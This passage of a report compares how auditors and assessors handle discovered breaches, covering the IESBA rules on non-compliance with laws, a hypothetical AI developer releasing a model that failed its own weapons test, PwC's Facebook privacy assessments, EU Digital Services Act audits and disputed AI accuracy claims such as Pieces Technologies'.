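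A practitioner giving assurance on a developer's refusal rate would be in the right-hand column, even though this practitioner is the one with a reason to open the evaluation logs. PwC's *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026), the accounting network's reply to a consultation on the provisions, reports from experience that staff on non-audit work may have a narrow scope, limited information and less access to the board. Technical evaluators such as METR have no duties under the code unless they are accountants or have agreed to follow it.

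A version of the provisions for sustainability assurance takes effect in December 2026. The ethics board wrote it for everyone who does this work, including non-accountants. An engineering firm could therefore come under similar rules by assuring a developer's sustainability report, but assuring the developer's separate safety claims would not bring it under them.

### How countries have changed the rule

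Much of Europe has adopted the code or something close to it. Of the 23 jurisdictions that provided information for Accountancy Europe's *IESBA's NOCLAR Post‑Implementation Review* (2026), 14 had adopted the provisions in full and two in part. Most of the others had equivalent requirements in national law or professional rules. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body based in London, adopts the code unaltered, according to its *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026).

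The American version removes most of the permission to disclose. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) adopted the framework from 30 June 2023, but changed it to fit AICPA's confidentiality obligations and US law, as its *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026) explains. AICPA's confidentiality rule forbids members in public practice to disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent, with exceptions such as subpoenas and disclosures that the law requires. In the river example, an American auditor with no legal duty to report would need the chemical company's permission to tell the regulator, and a company that has refused to stop pumping is unlikely to give it. The institute's rules also apply beyond its members, because many state licensing boards adopt its code in whole or in part.

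British law takes the opposite approach for auditors of regulated financial firms, including banks and insurers. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and regulations made in 2001, these auditors must report to the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority when, among other circumstances, they reasonably believe that the firm may have broken a relevant requirement and that the breach may be of material significance to the regulator. Under British auditing standards, a matter is normally of material significance if its nature or potential financial impact makes it likely, by itself, to require the regulator to investigate.

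Under the British duty, a matter's importance depends on what the regulator needs to know. A bank with weak controls on money laundering could owe its regulator an explanation long before the weakness costs it anything. The Act also protects an auditor who reports in good faith from a claim that the report broke a duty to the client. But this regime depends on a regulator with powers over the firm and a set of requirements that the auditor can check the firm against. It does not cover an AI developer that is not an authorised financial firm.

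South Africa also requires auditors to report what its Auditing Profession Act calls reportable irregularities to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). These are unlawful acts by a company's managers that involve fraud or theft, materially breach a duty to the company, or cause or are likely to cause material financial loss to the company or to its owners, creditors or investors. The definition does not include danger to the general public. Pollution that makes a town ill might qualify because of the cost to the company, but otherwise the auditor would have only the code's permission to report it.

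### A developer that fails its own safety test

Suppose an auditor reads an AI developer's board minutes, as auditors routinely do, and learns that the company's next model failed a test for helping with biological weapons. In its published safety framework, the developer promised not to release a model that failed this test until it had stronger safeguards. The safeguards are not ready, and the release is nine days away.

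If no law obliges the developer to follow its framework, the release may be reckless but not count as non-compliance. The auditor can still challenge the board, but these provisions give no permission to tell an authority. The auditor could look for another breach, since a developer that keeps telling customers it follows the framework may be breaking consumer protection law. But that breach would lie in the false statement, so the developer could end it by dropping the claim, without stopping the release.

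If a statute makes the framework binding, as some American states' laws do, the same release is a breach. The law must also be one that may be fundamental to the developer's business. A law on releasing its main product should pass that test, even if the largest fine is a tiny share of revenue. The breach is also not clearly inconsequential, because a model that helps people make weapons could affect the public very seriously. The auditor must raise the breach with the managers and, since the minutes show that the directors already know about it, with the board.

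It is harder to establish that the breach would cause substantial harm. A failed weapons test shows that the model can give dangerous help, but not that anyone will use that help or succeed with it. The environmental example favours the auditor because under it, endangering people is enough. The imminent-breach rule is less helpful because it covers a breach that "would cause" substantial harm, and most releases of a dangerous model might cause none. If the only failure were filing the test results late, it would be much easier to dismiss.

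Nine days is enough time for an urgent meeting with the board. If the directors postpone the release until the safeguards are ready, the auditor may not need to do anything more. If they go ahead, an auditor who belongs to ACCA could disclose the plan, provided local law allowed it and some authority had power over the release. An AICPA member would generally need the developer's consent unless the law required disclosure.

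In either case the auditor found the problem by chance. Under the code, accountants have duties when they become aware of a breach during their work, but they are not required to look for one. If the minutes had recorded only that the board "approved the launch schedule", the auditor would have had nothing to escalate.

### How often accountants use the provisions

There is no public count of the disclosures accountants have made under the code. The ethics board (IESBA) surveyed the profession and its regulators between April and July 2026 and planned to consider an analysis of the replies at its December meeting, according to its *Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations (NOCLAR) Post-Implementation Reviews (PIRs)*. Several replies show why a count would be difficult. The AICPA does not track reports to authorities and has no data on breaches its rules may have prevented or corrected. Its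 disciplinary investigations are confidential unless they end in a sanction affecting membership. The Dutch institute (NBA) surveyed 29 accounting organisations in 2022 and found a basic understanding of the rules, but its *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* reports no information on their effect.

PwC gave the most detail about actual cases. Its firms had found suspected fraud, bribery, money laundering, data breaches and failures to file documents, mostly during audits. They found non-compliance comparatively often at banks and insurers, where the law extends the audit to regulatory compliance. Some had reported cases to tax authorities, financial supervisors and other agencies where the law required it, but PwC describes no case in which a firm used the code's permission to report voluntarily.

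Most of the illegal conduct that accountants encounter seems far less serious than poisoning a river. In the *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026) by IRBA, the South African regulator, auditors said they most often met late accounts, tax problems and failures to register employees for statutory schemes. The great majority of questions to ACCA's advice line for UK members concern money laundering, and British law already requires accountants to report suspicions of it.

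The IRBA found that the provisions seemed to deter clients more when a breach also triggered compulsory reporting to an outside body, because clients then treated the matter as urgent. Without such a duty, the result depended more on the client's goodwill and on whether a regulator was likely to follow up. This fits the other replies, but the IRBA based its answer on discussions with only five audit firms, which have reasons to describe their own conduct favourably. Successes under the code may also go unrecorded, because nobody has a reason to publish a problem that a client fixed after a private warning.

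### Confidentiality, competence and liability

Confidentiality remains the main complaint about the provisions, which were meant to deal with it. The code waives its own duty of confidentiality for an accountant who makes a permitted disclosure. EY's *IESBA Post-Implementation Review* (2026) objects that this gives no meaningful protection unless local law also contains a waiver, and that the ethics board cannot cancel a promise of confidentiality in the auditor's contract with the client. EY also maintains that most jurisdictions neither require nor permit accountants to report the full range of matters in the code.

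EY says that the code's most significant difference from ISA 250, the international auditing standard on breaches of law, is the decision about telling an authority, and that the other steps largely repeat the standard. It also says that auditors often learn of breaches from managers who have already heard from an authority or are about to report the matter themselves. In those cases a disclosure by the auditor would add little. It would add more if a developer had not reported a safety failure, but the auditor would then need the legal protection that EY says is missing.

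Accountants also doubt their competence to judge the law. The ethics board answers that they need only the legal knowledge the engagement requires, that they may consult others, and that a court ultimately decides whether an act was illegal. This is a fair answer for an auditor who has found a suspicious payment, but it helps less when an auditor must decide whether a model "failed" a test, which may depend on how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards. The code's terms are also hard to apply. PwC finds the proper response highly subjective for matters that are neither clearly inconsequential nor substantially harmful, and the IRBA reports that auditors often need legal advice to apply these terms, which is harder for small firms.

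The replies differ on liability. PwC says that the countries it surveyed generally have laws protecting people who disclose breaches, and that people generally see these laws as effective. But it adds that in some places the laws may not cover a firm's partners, who usually sign the audit opinions. The Dutch law mainly protects people from retaliation such as dismissal or demotion, and the NBA warns that it does not automatically remove the risk of a lawsuit. An audit firm whose disclosure stopped a developer's product launch would worry about being sued.

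The ethics board responds by making legal protection one of the factors an auditor considers when deciding whether to disclose. An auditor without protection may reasonably stay silent, which protects the auditor but leaves the public uninformed. PwC sees no need to change the provisions, but wants the ethics board to press governments to protect accountants who report breaches, including those not legally required to report.

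## Facebook's privacy assessments by PwC

Wells Fargo's auditors came across the misconduct while checking the bank's accounts. Facebook, by contrast, had to hire an outside firm specifically to check how it protected its users' privacy, so a small financial effect was no reason for the firm to ignore a privacy failure. Facebook hired PwC, which concluded in three successive reports that the company's privacy controls worked. The third report covered February 2015 to February 2017, when Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of its users.

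### The 2012 order

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. For example, Facebook had told users they could share information with friends only, but apps that those friends used could still collect it, according to a later lawsuit that shareholders brought on the company's behalf (Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, *Consolidated Shareholder Derivative Complaint*, 2018). The law did not let the FTC seek a fine for this (FTC, 2012), but the agency could seek fines if Facebook broke the order that settled the case.

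The order took effect in August 2012. It required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. It also required an assessment by a qualified, objective and independent professional within 180 days, and another every two years for twenty years, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011).

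FTC officials called these assessments audits and described them as demanding. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), a critique by a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, quotes David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau. Vladeck said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were meeting the commitments in their privacy policies. But Facebook's order did not define an assessment. It required only that the assessor use procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession, so Facebook and PwC could choose among several kinds of engagement.

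### How PwC reached its conclusion

Facebook and PwC chose an attestation, in which managers make a written assertion and an accountant gives an opinion on it. In the Facebook (2013) submission to the FTC, which contains PwC's first report, Facebook's managers asserted that the company had a comprehensive privacy programme "based on Company-specific criteria" and that its controls were effective. PwC examined the assertion under American attestation standards and agreed with it.

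Facebook wrote the criteria for PwC's assessments, using as a guide the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, a framework from the American and Canadian accountants' institutes. One of the framework's ten principles is that a company discloses personal information to third parties only for purposes it has stated and with the person's consent. In 2015 Facebook's privacy programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to a letter from Facebook (2015). Gray argues that the company's list bears no resemblance to the framework, but acknowledges that the profession only recommends using the framework, so Facebook was free to write its own criteria.

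The choice of criteria can decide the result of an assessment. For example, a company's criterion might be that staff review each new app before it can collect user data. An assessor can take a sample of apps, find a completed review for each one, and correctly report that the control works. The test would not detect a developer who passed the review and then sold the data.

PwC's opinion was narrower than what Vladeck had promised. PwC said it was not responsible for Facebook's compliance with privacy laws or with the self-regulatory codes Facebook had committed to follow. It judged the controls effective "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". It addressed the report to Facebook's management and restricted its use to management and the FTC, so the people whose privacy was at stake were not among the intended users.

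Critics often say that PwC relied on management's assertions. This is true of most assurance work if it means that management's assertion is the claim the practitioner tests. The more serious charge is that PwC accepted managers' word as evidence, which the released documents do not show. By Facebook's account, thirteen people spent fifteen weeks on site for the first report, held more than 65 meetings, and examined written policies and samples of data. For the third report, PwC (2017) used inquiry, observation, and inspection or examination.

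The public cannot tell how much weight PwC gave to each method. The Daily Herald reported that redactions in the 54-page third report hide exactly what PwC studied. Gray points out that an "inquiry" could consist of asking employees routine questions that repeat the managers' assertions. Her warning about the term is fair, but she does not show that PwC did this.

The FTC's staff questioned the scope of the work. In June 2015 they asked how far PwC had covered the companies that Facebook had bought. PwC sent its answer to Facebook, its client, to forward to the FTC, and offered to speak to the staff directly. It said it had excluded independently run affiliates because the order covered only Facebook itself, but had tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. In June 2017 the staff asked about acquisitions again. Facebook had by then known about Cambridge Analytica for about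 eighteen months, but Facebook's reply describes no question from the FTC about outside app developers.

### What Facebook knew and what PwC knew

The data came from an app made by a company called GSR, which collected it from Facebook in June 2014 and passed it to Cambridge Analytica. The collection therefore fell within PwC's second assessment period, which also ended in a favourable conclusion. Facebook's executives learned of the misuse in December 2015, during the third period, and did not tell the affected users at the time, as CBS News reported from Mark Zuckerberg's testimony. The number of people affected was 87 million, according to the EPIC (2018) announcement that it had obtained the third report. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a campaign group that requested the assessments under freedom of information law.)

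PwC dated that report 12 April 2017, sixteen months after Facebook's executives found out. In it, PwC concluded that the controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' privacy throughout the period.

Nobody outside the two companies has established whether Facebook told PwC about the transfer. The redacted report does not settle the question, and PwC declined to comment, according to AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018). 9to5Mac noted that it was also unclear whether Facebook had to tell PwC. PwC may not have known about the transfer, or it may have known and decided that the transfer did not change its conclusion. It could also have discussed the transfer in a passage that the FTC redacted. Critics who say that Facebook deceived its assessor, or that PwC ignored the transfer, go beyond the published evidence.

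PwC could argue in partial defence that a transfer in 2014 does not prove that the controls were ineffective later, because Facebook restricted developers' access to data in 2015. But Facebook's response to the discovery fell within the third period. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said in 2018 that the company had obtained a legal certification that Cambridge Analytica no longer had the data, but "we didn't audit them". Facebook had listed safeguards for outside developers among the main features of its privacy programme, so an assessor who knew of the case would have had good reason to ask whether a developer's written promise was an adequate safeguard.

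PwC had raised a related problem once before, in a caveat to its first report. The caveat concerned the makers of phones and other devices, some of which could retrieve data about users' friends, according to *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* by the regulatory news service MLex. MLex argued that the FTC therefore could not claim it had not been warned. The FTC received the caveat in 2013 in a confidential report with a favourable conclusion, and PwC reached the same conclusion in its next two reports.

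### Criticism of the assessments

Before the scandal, the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle had argued that policymakers mistook such assessments for formal audits, which allowed both the FTC and the companies to present them as more effective than they were. A security expert whom Gray quotes compares this type of certification to a high jump in which the company sets its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company cleared it.

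Gray's strongest criticism is about what the criteria left out. In the redacted reports on Facebook and Google, she found no sign that the companies had mapped where users' data went, so nobody could have checked whether it went somewhere it shouldn't have. She also found no comparison of the companies' practices with their public statements about privacy outside the official policy. But she writes that attestation with sufficiently detailed criteria would look very much like an audit.

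The firms and the FTC have said little in direct reply. PwC appeared to concede to the *New York Times* that an audit and an assessment are different, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Facebook's 2013 covering letter had called the first assessment comprehensive and the examination exhaustive. Maureen Ohlhausen, an FTC commissioner, offered a different defence in a 2015 case against the identity protection company LifeLock, arguing that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. This would be fair to a company that had hired a rigorous assessor in good faith. But if the company had also written the criteria, a weak assessment could protect it from the regulator.

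The FTC did not treat PwC's approval as a defence for Facebook. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, the US government filed a complaint in July 2019 that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. One of the complaint's three allegations was that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, the opposite of what PwC had reported. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether the programme was reasonable.

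### The assessor under the 2019 order

The new terms appear in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) and took effect in April 2020. Several address weaknesses in the earlier assessments.

**Appointment and removal.** Facebook still selects the assessor, but a privacy committee of independent directors must approve the choice. The FTC's enforcement chief for consumer protection and the Justice Department also have authority to approve it. Facebook can remove an assessor only if a majority of the committee votes for it. The assessor meets the committee at least every quarter, with no managers present for part of each meeting.

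The order sets out the required privacy programme in ten parts, and the assessor must judge how well Facebook has carried out each one. Facebook must, for example, test outside developers' compliance with its terms at least once a year. Facebook still designs many of the safeguards, but it no longer decides what the programme as a whole must cover. The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence examined, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. No finding may rely "primarily" on assertions by management, and the assessor must sign a statement to that effect. This wording still allows some use of managers' statements as supporting evidence.

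Like the evaluator of an AI model, the assessor depends on the company for access. The order therefore requires Facebook to disclose all material facts and hand over all relevant information, unless it can reasonably claim legal privilege. Facebook must also send the assessor details of its privacy decisions before each quarterly committee meeting. If these clauses had applied in 2015, there would have been little doubt that Facebook had to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

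The assessor must keep all documents relevant to an assessment for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a written request. It cannot withhold any of them on grounds of confidentiality, trade secrets or privilege. This lets FTC staff check what an "inquiry" consisted of, even if the public cannot.

**Incident reports.** Facebook itself must also report to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days when it has confirmed that an outside party has, or probably has, obtained, used or shared the data of 500 or more users in breach of its platform terms. It must update the report every 30 days until it has finished its investigation and any repairs.

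This escalation trigger has no financial threshold. The Cambridge Analytica transfer affected 174,000 times the minimum number of users needed to trigger it. If Facebook had confirmed the breach in December 2015, the FTC and PwC would have heard of it by the end of January 2016, more than a year before the assessment period ended.

The trigger has two weaknesses. The 30-day reporting period begins only when Facebook confirms an incident, so a slow investigation delays the report. The trigger also depends on platform terms that Facebook writes, so if those terms allow a developer to collect data about users' friends, that collection does not count as an incident.

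The assessor reports new risks to the privacy committee each quarter but has no matching duty to alert the FTC. Facebook submits the finished assessment to the agency every two years. Gray had proposed that assessors report directly to the FTC, but the order did not require this. An assessor who found a serious problem early in a two-year period could tell the committee within three months. The FTC might not learn of it until the assessment arrived, unless the agency asked for the working papers or the problem was a reportable incident.

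### Results since 2020

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering the six months to April 2021. Protiviti stated in its report that it had not relied primarily on managers' assertions. It found gaps and weaknesses and concluded that "substantial additional work is required", MLex reported.

Facebook put more weight on the favourable passages. In its covering letter, it quoted Protiviti's phrases "extensive investments" and "meaningful progress", and the finding that the company had established the key foundations of an effective programme. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), the company's chief privacy officer, told the public that the FTC agreement had improved virtually every aspect of how Facebook protected privacy.

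The new order required Protiviti to look for gaps, and it was assessing a programme that Facebook had just rebuilt, so its criticism does not prove that it was more diligent than PwC. But the FTC now had a list of shortcomings from an assessor whose working papers it could inspect. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tighter restrictions on the company, by then called Meta, citing weaknesses Protiviti had found. Meta disputed the FTC's power to change the order, and the FTC issued a decision on that question in November 2024, according to its *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

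Users learned much less from the assessment. MLex requested it under freedom of information law and waited four months for additional sections. According to *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021), the redactions were so extensive that nobody could judge whether the company was fully complying with the order.

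## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of every very large online platform and search engine, whether or not it has done anything wrong, whereas Facebook's privacy assessments came out of a settlement with one company. The audit is meant to make the reports that platforms publish about themselves more reliable. Zornetta (2026) counts the audit requirement, Article 37, among the Act's most significant innovations.

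### Which platforms and which duties

The European Commission can designate a service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the company that runs it must then pay for an independent audit (Google, 2025). The audit covers all the platform's duties under Chapter III of the Act and any codes of conduct the company has signed.

Some of these duties are simple, such as naming a contact point for public authorities, but others are very broad. Under Article 34, platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Under Article 35, platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. As with impact materiality,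 harm to the public counts regardless of its financial effect on the company.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance on each duty. They test the platform's internal controls, analyse whether it complied and, where they have doubts, run further tests, including tests of algorithms. The platform must give them access to its data, staff, premises and test environments. An error in the test environment can be a misstatement, so a platform would be making a misstatement if it gave its auditor a less harmful version of its recommendation algorithm than the one users get.

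When the Act requires a platform to publish information, the auditor must also check it for material errors and omissions that could make it misleading. The check covers only this required information, so an AI developer's report on its weapons tests would normally fall outside it. The regulation mentions chat features built on large language models, but as parts of a designated platform.

### A materiality threshold without money

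The regulation defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, alone or together, "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". The auditor sets a threshold for each duty, in numbers or in words, and states it in the report.

When someone reports illegal content, the platform must tell them what it decided. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 reports and finds that the platform never replied to 30 of them. With this 3% failure rate, the platform passes if the auditor tolerates 5% and fails if the auditor tolerates 2%, regardless of the platform's revenue.

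The definition of materiality is circular, however. A deviation is material if it would change the auditor's conclusion, but the regulation does not say how large a deviation should change it. Two auditors could examine the same 1,000 reports and disagree about whether a deviation is material. A percentage is also little help with systemic risks, because nobody can measure what share of a risk to elections a platform has left untreated. The auditor has to describe the threshold for these risks in words.

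The criteria come partly from the platform. Before the audit begins, it gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. The auditor then reaches one of three conclusions on each duty:

- positive, if the platform complied
- positive with comments, if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that do not affect the conclusion
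- negative, if it did not comply

An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak may still give a positive conclusion with a comment attached. Even if a platform fixes a breach before the audit ends, the auditor must record the period of non-compliance. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

Under a fixed rule, a single negative conclusion makes the overall audit opinion negative, whether the platform failed to protect children or left something out of a transparency report.

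### From the auditor to the public

The auditor delivers the report to the platform, which must send it without undue delay to the Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it, and may redact confidential parts.

If the audit opinion is not positive, the platform must adopt an "audit implementation report" within one month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The report sets out what the platform will do about each recommendation. The platform may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

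The delegated regulation neither requires nor empowers the auditor to report a finding directly to the Commission. However, the Commission can demand information about a suspected infringement from an audit firm under Article 67 of the Act.

A DSA audit has one advantage over Section 10A, the American rule under which KPMG never had to consider a report about Wells Fargo. Regulators receive the whole audit report, so the auditor does not have to decide whether a finding is serious enough to disclose outside the company. But the process is slow, and the auditor has no faster way to report an imminent danger. The 2025 audit of X, formerly Twitter, covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. X received the report around 1 September 2025 and had three months to publish it, so a breach in the first week of the period could have stayed out of public view for fifteen months.

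### Results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most detailed count of the results. KPMG is an audit firm with an interest in this market. Gjorgjiev (2026) gives matching totals.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
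| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Stripchat, an adult site, received the fully positive opinion, though KPMG had to infer it from the conclusions on individual duties. Two more services, the shopping platform Temu and the adult site XNXX, had not published audit reports by December 2025.

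More than 80% of services failed overall in 2025, although only 6% of the individual conclusions were negative. The formula explains most of the gap. Suppose an auditor reaches 60 conclusions, each with an independent 6% chance of being negative. The chance that none of them is negative is:

0.94^60 ≈ 0.02

If failures were independent of one another, only one platform in fifty would avoid a negative overall opinion. More avoided one in practice, partly because failures cluster at particular platforms. A regulator can learn very little about where the danger is from an overall opinion that nearly every platform fails, so the conclusions on individual duties matter more.

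The duties most closely connected with public harm often ended without a conclusion. These are KPMG's figures for the 2025 round, rounded to whole percentages:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect children (28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
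| Avoid deceptive design (25.1) | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Give researchers access to public data (40.12) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |
| Tell people what happened to their report (16.5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

The last of these duties is the easiest to count, and auditors reached negative conclusions on it more often than on any other. They were much less willing to say that a platform had failed to deal with a systemic risk.

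When auditors reached no conclusion, it was usually because the Commission was already investigating. This was the reason for most of the missing conclusions at Facebook and Instagram, whose auditors issued no overall opinion. The auditors of the fashion retailer Zalando cited insufficient evidence.

### X: two audits and a €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. The decision can be compared with two audits of the same duties by different firms. FTI Consulting did the first, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), and BDO did the second, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

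| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, September 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid deceptive design (25.1) | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements (39.1 to 39.3) | Positive on one part, positive with comments on two | No conclusion | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data (40.12) | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI and the Commission agreed only on deceptive design, apparently for different reasons. In its summary, FTI criticized X for having no established and repeatable process for spotting manipulative features. The Commission found that a specific feature, the blue tick, misled people. Anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

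FTI and the Commission disagreed about X's advertising archive. FTI found that X complied, and suggested a better search function and smaller download files. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the Commission found the archive insufficiently transparent and so unreliable that researchers and campaign groups could not use it to examine potential threats. FTI also gave a positive conclusion without comments on access to data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission found that researchers could no longer access the data independently and that X's procedures for granting access were full of obstacles.

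A reader who relied on the 2024 audit would have been reassured about two of the three duties for which the Commission later fined X. This does not prove that FTI was careless, because the Commission can compel evidence and may have looked at different months. FTI also wrote that it had collected less evidence in some areas because X regarded the information as commercially or legally privileged.

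BDO avoided contradicting the Commission by reaching no conclusion on any of the ten provisions under investigation, five of which contain the three duties in the table. It said it lacked documents explaining the Commission's reasons and criteria, so it could not identify all the risks or design suitable tests. This is a weak reason for leaving researchers' access untested, since an auditor can apply for the data and see what happens. The delegated regulation also requires auditors to adapt their methods and gather more evidence when they have reasonable doubts, and a formal investigation is a good reason to doubt. But BDO was in a difficult position, because positive conclusions could have been overturned within months, as FTI's were.

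BDO gave a negative overall opinion, although the regulation requires a negative conclusion on at least one duty for this and BDO had reached none. It wrote that the result would have been positive with comments without the ten provisions under investigation. X (2025) quoted this passage in its implementation report and pointed out that BDO had attributed the missing documents to circumstances beyond X's control. X planned no measures in response to the opinion because BDO had recommended none. The Commission's decision, by contrast, gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the blue tick and 90 to fix the other two breaches.

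### Procedures, criteria and fees

One criticism of these audits is that they examine a platform's procedures rather than the harm it does. BDO described its task as evaluating X's "systems and processes". For 14 duties, it checked only the design of the process because nobody had reported an occasion to use that process in the ten months under audit. These included the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A year earlier, FTI had complained that X's published figures did not show which kinds of illegal content had led to suspensions, which implies that X had suspended some users. An auditor concerned with harm would have asked why a platform of X's size reported no such cases.

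The regulation does not require auditors to work this way. They must assess whether measures against systemic risks are effective, including by comparing the risks before and after the platform introduced the measures. FTI found X's measures ineffective, but mostly because of gaps in procedures, such as weak age checks and no measurement of how well the controls worked. Evidence of harm to users is harder to get, and BDO warns that risk assessments depend on judgment and may miss unprecedented events.

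In the delegated regulation, the European Commission describes the audits as one of several sources of information for regulators. KPMG's enforcement figures are consistent with this. The Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information, most often about systemic risks. KPMG traces 15 investigations to the answers and attributes none of them to an audit report.

A more basic problem is that the Act doesn't define what makes a risk assessment "diligent" or a safeguard "proportionate", so platforms supply the benchmarks. BDO acknowledges that different but acceptable benchmarks can lead to materially different results. Even the meaning of reasonable assurance varied between auditors. BDO worked under ISAE 3000, while FTI used standards for information systems and defined it as a level of comfort short of a guarantee but adequate "given the likely benefits achieved".

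Publishing the benchmarks at least lets outsiders criticise them. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the 2024 reports. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to broad and subjective interpretation, and says auditors need more guidance. The Commission has begun to provide it with its July 2025 guidelines on protecting children, which are not binding but give auditors a standard that the platforms did not write. Under these guidelines, a platform may not simply take users' word for their age, and must verify age before showing high-risk content. KPMG expects the guidelines to become the main benchmark for the duty to protect children.

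The platform also chooses and pays the auditor, so the Commission has set conditions on the auditor's independence. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions, and it must attach its contract with the auditor to the report. FTI declared that its fee did not depend on the result and that its team had done no other work for X in the previous twelve months. These rules address bribes and conflicts of interest better than the auditor's wish to be hired again.

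X changed auditors between the rounds, from FTI to BDO. FTI had given it negative conclusions on at least seven duties, including protecting children and reducing systemic risks, and BDO gave it none. X may have improved by following FTI's recommendations, and nothing in either report suggests that it replaced FTI because of the result. But the delegated regulation would have allowed it to, since the platform selects the auditor and no regulator has to approve the choice.

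## Misreported and disputed test results, from a hospital tool to frontier models

Companies that sell AI systems often support their claims with a single test result, such as an error rate or a score on a set of tasks. Unlike the platforms under the DSA, they usually publish these figures without an outside audit. A figure can mislead even if it is calculated correctly, because it depends on which cases the testers chose, how they set up the system and how they marked the answers. Regulators in Texas and Washington have challenged two fairly simple accuracy claims. Two 2026 results for OpenAI's models are harder to judge, because in each case the testers published very different figures.

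### Pieces Technologies and the 1-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. Such software sometimes "hallucinates", or presents something false as fact, such as a drug that nobody prescribed. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's office.

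The attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's consumer protection law. In September 2024 he announced a settlement and said the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said his press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement did not establish the true rate.

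An earlier claim by the company gives some reason for doubt. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, after its software had written more than a million summaries. The later claim, 1 in 100,000, was a hundred times stronger. Both could be true, since the product may have improved, but a hospital would want to know what Pieces had measured in the meantime. By September 2024 the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, of which about 54 would contain a severe error at the later rate and about 5,400 at the earlier one.

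Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024), but Pieces paid none. It had announced a $25 million funding round about a week earlier. An auditor of its accounts would have found no fine and no figures that needed correcting.

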